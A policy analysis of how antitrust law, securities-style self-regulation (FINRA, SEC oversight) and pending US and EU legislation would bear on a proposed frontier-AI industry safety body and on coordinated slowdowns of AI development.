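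The most serious legal challenge is in horse racing. In 2020 Congress put a private, non-profit Authority in charge of doping and racetrack safety, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled against the Authority's enforcement powers. According to FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026), the court's reason was that the law transferred executive power to a private organisation without enough federal control. Congress had already given the Commission more power over the Authority's rules, but that amendment did not save the Authority's power to enforce them. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, has twice upheld the same enforcement scheme, so the Supreme Court will probably have to settle the disagreement.

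None of this affects SAFA as its founders have planned it, since the government would give it no power. It matters a great deal for Hassabis's proposal that the United States eventually ban models that fail the body's tests. Such a ban would be close to expulsion for a company that depends on one model, so under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a government agency would probably have to review the test result before the ban took effect. Given how long Black waited for the SEC, the agency would need a deadline measured in weeks. It would be safer for private testers to report their findings and for the government to decide whether to block the model.

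The racing case also suggests that opponents would sue in Texas, where the Fifth Circuit's ruling binds lower courts. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has its headquarters there.

### Five joint actions, from safest to riskiest

The table ranks actions an AI industry body might take without any new law. The ranking is a judgement based on the cases, and no court has ruled on any of these actions in frontier AI.

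| Joint action | Legal risk | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Low | Passing on prices, launch dates or unreleased products' scores | Limits on what members may share and how they may use it |
| Agreeing on tests | Fairly low | Rivals alone write the tests | Open membership, outside experts, appeals |
| Withholding a model until it has passed a review | Moderate | Competitors decide, or the delay exceeds what the tests need | A fixed period and independent decision-makers |
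| Shutting out a non-member | High | The outsider loses something it cannot replace | The same published conditions for everyone, with a hearing |
| Slowing development together | Very high | Any agreement on how fast to go | A government order |

**Sharing threat data.** When one company tells the others about a jailbreak, every product gets safer without anyone losing sales. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk is that companies also share competitive information. If a warning about a model's dangerous biology skills also revealed its planned launch date, rivals could adjust their own launches. The Frontier Model Forum's limits on how members may use shared information are a good protection against this.

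**Agreeing on tests.** Courts generally judge shared standards by the rule of reason, because buyers benefit from being able to compare products. Under a 2004 law, a standards organisation that notifies the two antitrust agencies can limit its liability to the plaintiff's actual losses instead of three times that amount. To qualify, the organisation needs open and balanced procedures, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The law doesn't protect the companies that take part, so SAFA could qualify while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic remained exposed to triple damages. The boiler and plastic pipe cases show how that exposure arises.

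**Withholding a model.** A company is free to hold back its own model on its own initiative, but a binding 30-day wait is an agreement among competitors to delay their products. SAFA could defend the wait as a necessary part of testing, which gives buyers better information, but only if it lasted no longer than the tests required. A penalty such as an 18-day suspension of Company A's model would be harder to defend, because it would take a product off the market while Company A's rivals kept selling. SAFA could not rely on Company A's agreement to the rule, since the Guild's members had also agreed to theirs. Its defense would be much stronger if people with no stake in any rival had made the decision.

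The legal risk of shutting out a non-member depends on what it loses. Refusing to let it use SAFA's logo would be fairly safe if it could apply on the same terms as anyone else, but cutting off its computing would not be. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer complained that a gas industry association had refused to approve its heater and that gas companies then refused to supply gas to customers who used it. The Supreme Court held that this, if true, broke the Sherman Act. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be in the gas companies' position if they agreed to host only certified models.

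An agreement among AI companies to develop more slowly would restrict supply, as a cartel does. The companies would argue in their defence that competition makes AI dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected almost the same argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let an industry argue that competition is bad for the public.

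Antitrust authorities have twice acted against carmakers over a similar kind of restraint. In 1969 the Justice Department accused four American manufacturers of using a joint programme against smog to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers were delaying a safety improvement, whereas AI companies that agreed to slow down would be delaying a danger. That difference is important morally but probably not legally after *Professional Engineers*, although lawyers could argue that a slowdown protects competition over safety.

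The risk is already more than theoretical. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. Nine days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reported that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating a slowdown at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and public support for the same idea is not itself an agreement, but the suit makes further talks between the companies riskier. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis wanted his proposed body to have the power to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. A body under a federal agency could perhaps do that on the agency's orders. SAFA could not safely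 do it by a vote of its members, though they could jointly ask Congress for a law, because courts protect joint lobbying.

### The cartel charge

Aidan Gomez made the charge in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* on 13 September, the day after Amodei's call. He used the word "cartel" deliberately and gave two precedents. In 1975 the SEC recognised three credit-rating agencies for use in its capital rules without publishing how others could qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. In 1985 European carmakers obtained an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for them to give up control over who sold and serviced them.

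Governments granted the privileges in both examples, so the examples are good evidence against giving the leading laboratories an exemption or an official role that nobody else can obtain. They are weaker evidence against a voluntary body whose certificate customers can ignore. The charge also combines two complaints. One is that the founders would write standards that suit themselves, a familiar abuse that open procedures can limit. The other is that they would jointly set the pace of development, which is closer to what "cartel" means and which open procedures would not prevent.

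Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026) reports a criticism similar to Gomez's from Zack Kass, who also called coordinating on safety "a very hard problem". Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that the leading companies could hold together like the oil exporters' cartel, because their executives are too competitive and Zuckerberg wants no part of it. That is a reason to worry less about an effective cartel, but companies can be liable for an agreement that breaks antitrust law even if it fails.

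The laboratories' best answer to the charge is Hassabis's proposal, which came out two months earlier. It exempts smaller models, so most startups that might compete with Cohere would face no burden. Axios reports that independent experts would have a majority on the board. If SAFA adopted those terms, it could fairly deny that three companies were writing rules for everybody else. But the reported plan for SAFA has neither a settled board nor a federal overseer, so for now Hassabis's proposal describes a different body. OpenAI then called on 21 September for international technical standards under American leadership, which would widen participation without settling who votes.

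### Proposals for a safe harbour

A *safe harbour* protects companies from liability if they stay within stated limits. The AI companies have asked for more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. As the headline indicates, the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", but accept that safety talks should happen under a suitable structure.

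Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, made a much narrower proposal in July 2026. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that their bill would exempt AI laboratories only when they share information about threats. The exemption would reassure nervous lawyers, and companies might share more as a result. But sharing threat information is the activity that least needs protection, and members of the Frontier Model Forum already do it without the exemption.

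Most antitrust specialists seem to want something between the two. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of them whether competitors need special protection when they slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety. Few wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One contributor feared that agencies might start weighing safety benefits against lost competition, which *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids and the agencies lack the expertise to do. Another pointed to a long record of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one was willing to consider an exemption, warning of a "slippery slope" if companies coordinated without one. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the contributors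 beside their answers, so the survey is useful for its arguments but doesn't reliably measure specialists' opinions.

Companies can already ask for such guidance. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave them more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One is the *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department states whether it would currently challenge a planned arrangement. SAFA could submit its draft rules on testing, waiting periods and penalties before any member signed them, and publish the answer. This route suits arrangements in the middle of the ranking, whose legality depends on their details.

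But a letter states only the department's present intentions, which can change with a new administration, and it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. X could have sued GARM's advertisers even if GARM had held a letter. Only Congress could give SAFA firmer protection. For example, it could exempt a penalty from antitrust suits only if a federal official with no stake in the industry had reviewed the decision and had the power to overturn it. That review would meet the test the Supreme Court set in the case of North Carolina's dentists, and it would also answer much of Alpine's complaint about FINRA.

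## Putting a government supervisor behind the body

An official who could overturn SAFA's penalties would have one of the powers the SEC has over FINRA. The SEC also controls FINRA's rulebook and can punish FINRA itself. Most of these powers come from section 19 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934.

### The SEC's powers over FINRA

After publishing a rule that FINRA proposes, the SEC has 45 days to approve it, reject it or open proceedings. Extensions can lengthen this to 240 days, after which the proposal takes effect if the SEC has not decided. Minor changes, such as those to most fees, take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC must approve any proposal that is consistent with the Act, even if it would have preferred a different rule.

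The SEC can also add to, amend or delete FINRA's rules on its own initiative. It has seldom done so, and courts have limited this power. In 1988 it adopted a rule barring the exchanges and the NASD from listing companies that cut their existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck the rule down two years later because Congress had not given the SEC control over how companies distribute votes.

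The SEC hears appeals against FINRA's penalties and can also review a case without an appeal, but it cannot increase a penalty. It can review only penalties and refusals of membership or access. If FINRA clears a firm or never opens a case, the SEC can act only by bringing its own case against the firm or accusing FINRA of failing to enforce the rules.

For that failure, the SEC can censure a self-regulator, restrict its activities, remove its officers, suspend it for up to a year or revoke its registration. It can also inspect the self-regulator's records at any time.

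The SEC uses some of these powers daily and others almost never. Self-regulators, most of them stock exchanges, send it well over a thousand rule changes a year, including a few dozen from FINRA. The SEC rarely rejects a FINRA proposal outright. A doubtful proposal is more likely to come back in a different form, as the expungement reform did. Few disciplinary cases reach the SEC, because firms settle most of them and give up the right to appeal.

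Sanctions against the self-regulators come years apart. After the cases against the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, the SEC sanctioned FINRA in 2011. The director of FINRA's Kansas City office had someone alter the minutes of staff meetings hours before SEC inspectors received them. According to the SEC, this was the third time in eight years that an employee of FINRA or the NASD had given it altered or misleading documents. In 2013 the SEC fined the Chicago Board Options Exchange $6 million for failing to police a member's abusive short selling. The exchange's staff had edited the member's written defence to the SEC.

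The SEC has never suspended FINRA or revoked its registration, and the threat is hardly credible because thousands of brokerages would immediately be left without a regulator. A supervisor of SAFA would need smaller penalties that it could realistically use, such as removing an executive or taking over one of SAFA's duties.

The SEC also does not inspect everything. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had concentrated on FINRA's regulatory programmes. The SEC had paid little or no attention to FINRA's governance and executive pay, two of the areas where members' influence is easiest to find.

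### How the SEC missed Madoff

A supervisor helps only if it checks things for itself. In August 2009, the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published a report on why the agency had not caught Bernard Madoff, who had confessed the previous December. Customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

Kotz counted six substantial complaints to the SEC between 1992 and 2008. The most detailed came from Harry Markopolos, a Boston financial analyst, whose 2005 memo, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund Is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. The SEC examined Madoff's business three times and investigated it twice, but never established whether he was buying any shares.

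Examiners in Washington drafted a letter asking the NASD for independent data on Madoff's trades but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. The New York office began its own examination and only later learned about Washington's, from Madoff. In May 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the Depository Trust Company, which holds most American shares on behalf of brokers and banks. One inquiry there would have revealed the fraud. Madoff later told the inspector general that he expected the investigators to call the depository the following Monday and thought he was finished.

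Kotz found no evidence of bribery or improper influence. The staff were inexperienced, accepted Madoff's explanations and suspected him of lesser offences, such as trading ahead of customers. The examinations even did some harm, because Madoff mentioned them to hesitant investors as proof that his business was sound.

These are largely the mistakes that the NFA's auditors made at Peregrine and the NASD's examiners made with Stanford. A federal agency that supervised SAFA by reading SAFA's files would miss whatever SAFA had missed. It would need the right to test models and question employees itself, and staff who knew what to look for.

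### Europe's disinformation code

Finance had a statute before it had the NASD, whereas the European Union began with a voluntary code for internet platforms and later made it part of a legal regime.

Facebook, Google, Twitter and others signed the Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. They promised, among other things, to stop advertising money from reaching sites that spread false stories and to publish reports on their progress. A stronger version followed in 2022, with 34 signatories. Twitter left the following year.

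The Digital Services Act gave the European Commission, the Union's executive, a way to enforce such promises, although it didn't make the disinformation code compulsory. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the Union must assess and reduce the risks they create, and pay for an independent audit every year. In February 2025 the Commission endorsed the code as a code of conduct under the Act, effective 1 July. Auditors now check whether the signatories keep their promises. Signing the code and complying with it helps a platform show that it is reducing its risks, and refusing to take part without explanation can count against it.

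Some companies reconsidered their promises as the date approached. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube's rankings. A company may withdraw a voluntary promise once somebody can enforce it, and SAFA's members could do the same if Congress planned to adopt SAFA's rules. A law that adopted the rules should therefore use the text as it stood on an earlier date.

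X was still bound by the Act after it left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million for misleading users with its blue check marks, keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructing researchers' access to data. The Act itself prohibits all three, so X was liable whether or not it had signed the code.

### Backstops that AI companies already have

The European Union's AI Act works in much the same way. It has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice published that July describes one way to meet them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show another way that it meets them.

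Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. An industry body could rely on these powers to back up any of its own rules that overlap with the code. The Act also applies to Meta, which SAFA's planners expect to leave out of the first round.

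American states have gone less far. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), acting too early could lock in bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed, so the law lets companies design their own safeguards and lets the government check what they disclose.

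SB 53 could supply the legal force and whistleblower protection that an industry body lacks. If a member wrote SAFA's waiting period into its published framework, breaking it would also break California law, and resigning from SAFA would not undo the breach. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so the biology team at Company A would have legal protection if it reported the missing virus test.

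But a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Fines are also capped at $1 million per violation, which Company A's model would earn in about 70 minutes at $20 million a day.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and puts an office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, in charge of overseeing developers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors SAFA plans to certify would then have work that developers could not cancel, because the law would require it.

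### Federal approval without a published rule

The US government can already hold back a model. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in the summer of 2026, but at the government's request it released the model only to a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch, a step that the Center for American Progress describes as formalising government approval of frontier models. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

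These interventions show that the government can act within days, but they also show the drawbacks of power without a public rule. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the process could tell which models the administration's framework covered or who had access to it. A company whose launch is blocked under an unpublished framework has no published rule to cite in an appeal, and a rival can't tell whether the government treated both companies alike. SAFA could give its evidence to officials with this power, but it could not predict what they would do with it.

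### Three bills in Congress

In September, senators negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill were making no progress, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had put forward three substantial proposals. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

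The FRONTIER Act, from Democratic Representative Lori Trahan, leaves the most to private organisations. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes the July version, which Republican Jay Obernolte co-led. Companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million would have to publish and follow a safety framework and pass an annual audit. Those that spend at least $10 billion and have at least $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor with a federal licence and access to their unredacted records at any time. If the assessor found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

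The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order or up to 90 days under a final one. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This process is much closer to the protection Alpine sought from FINRA than to Black's four-and-a-half-year case at the SEC.

An industry body would fit most easily into the FRONTIER bill. The bill would require companies' frameworks to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, so SAFA's standards could gain legal force without SAFA becoming a regulator. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether the assessors were still independent of the AI companies.

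The July version has weak points, however. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it. As developers learn to build capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The European law sets its initial threshold at 10²⁵ operations and lets the Commission add models that fall below it. The assessor would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and honest experts could easily disagree about that.

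Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. Schiff introduced the bill on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. Independent organisations would do the testing, so an industry body could help set their methods, but the government would decide whether to approve a release.

The SAFE AI Act would leave an industry body the least to do. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, released an outline in November and a draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models against federal standards before any internal or external use. Hashim and colleagues call the Act the strongest of the three and point to a clause that would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight.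 They think the clause would in effect allow the agency to ban fully automated AI research. Antitrust law would make it risky for SAFA to adopt such a limit itself.

The act's main weakness is timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not begin until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028.

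None of the three has much chance of becoming law in this Congress, which ends in early January. The sponsors will have to start again in the next one, when Democrats will control both houses. They will also need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT."

The sponsors have at least become more willing to preserve state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years. July's FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports. By December, none of the three bills would displace stronger state laws.

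| Backstop | Date | What it would add to an industry body |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 | Large fines, and orders to withdraw a model from Europe |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Legal force for a company's own framework; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; a state office to oversee developers |
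| Illinois's SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Compulsory yearly audits |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill; July version gave the regulator 180 days to write the main rules | Licensed assessors; suspension of a model for 45 or 90 days |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Federal approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft; emergency orders almost at once, most of the rest after 18 months | Federal standards, evaluators inside companies, power to block |

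Fines alone would not deter Company A under the American measures. If the 30-day wait were part of its framework, July's FRONTIER Act would allow a fine of up to $1 million a day. Releasing 18 days early could therefore cost the company $18 million, far less than the $360 million it stood to gain. A suspension would cost it far more than the fine. If the company defied the suspension, it could face fines of $10 million a day and, if it did so wilfully, criminal charges. In Europe, a company with $30 billion in revenue could be fined up to $900 million, so the fine could exceed the gain.

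### Who should supervise

Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, wrote for the Roosevelt Institute in September 2026 that a self-regulatory organisation should be only a small part of public regulation. Experience in finance supports this view. FINRA works alongside state regulators, private lawsuits, securities laws it did not write, and an agency that can sue its members. Without these, FINRA would be little more than the NASD's committees.

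A coalition that includes Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute made a similar request to Senate leaders in a letter calling for government-set standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, points to social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. Jacobs was the most blunt, saying "No industry gets to police itself" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, which announced the SAFE AI outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). All of these proposals face the difficulty of finding expert staff, and the Madoff case shows the danger of examiners knowing much less than the person they are questioning.

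In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the White House accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that it leaves questions open. Speed is the best argument for a voluntary standard. The companies signed in September and have to hire auditors by the end of December, whereas the SAFE AI Act's main measures would take another 18 months after it passed. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard as soon as a test goes out of date. But the benefit of getting auditors quickly is modest when nobody has defined what an auditor is and the auditor reports to the company that pays it.

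The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) takes a position between these two. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. That consensus partly reflects what legislators have managed to enact. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a much tougher bill, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later.

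In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, rejects both a federal regulator and trust in the companies. Gadinis points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. This would apply to a new AI agency and to the Treasury's plan for a FINRA-like body that reports to one of its officials. It also applies to the SEC, so FINRA itself no longer has an independent supervisor. A president could have a favoured company's penalty cancelled, and the public might never learn why.

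Gadinis would copy accounting instead. The accounting profession set up an international standards committee in London in 1973, and for a quarter of a century it operated like a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. From 2001 its successor had full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained only a veto over appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. For AI, Gadinis proposes a similar board to write the standard and a corps of auditors to check each laboratory against it.

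This is the best answer to the problem of a political supervisor, and it would make foreign governments more likely to accept the standards. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will hesitate to accept an American industry-funded body as the judge of international standards.

Government also played a larger part in the history of accounting than it does in Gadinis's proposal. The club reformed because the SEC put pressure on it. Companies obey the standards because securities law makes them publish accounts, and the American standards board has had reliable funding since 2002 because Congress imposed a fee on listed companies.

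Political pressure still reached the international board. In October 2008, when European officials threatened to change one of its rules themselves, the board skipped its usual public consultation and let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them. Self-regulation went worse in auditing. American accountants reviewed one another's work until the Enron and WorldCom frauds, after which Congress created a board under the SEC to inspect them. An AI standards board might manage without a government supervisor for a while, but this history gives little reason to think that its auditors could.

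In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a federal power to block risky training. He also wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A government order binds every American competitor at once, which removes the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its own promise to pause. A company that obeys such an order is also not joining a cartel.

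Amodei's essay goes further than the draft bill Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers a month earlier. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft fell well short of the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Lawmakers will learn more from which of the three bills Anthropic supports, and which amendments it asks for, than from the essay.

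Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture". The leading laboratories can afford evaluators and lawyers, while smaller rivals may be unable to, so a company can sincerely want a safety rule and still profit from it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who helped stop the federal plan, told reporters in December 2025 that separate state laws would bring the industry to a halt. Nvidia sells chips to nearly every laboratory and would lose sales if they slowed down. California's law has now been in force for most of a year, and the companies it covers have kept releasing stronger models. We can't tell from one modest law what fifty different ones would do, but this record weakens the claim that state rules by themselves stop development.

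The boiler and plastic pipe cases showed that capture is a serious objection, but it applies more strongly to SAFA than to the bills. Congress has to debate a law in public, a regulator has to publish its draft rules for comment, and a company that loses out can go to court. Under the reported plan, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could write SAFA's rules without any of these checks.
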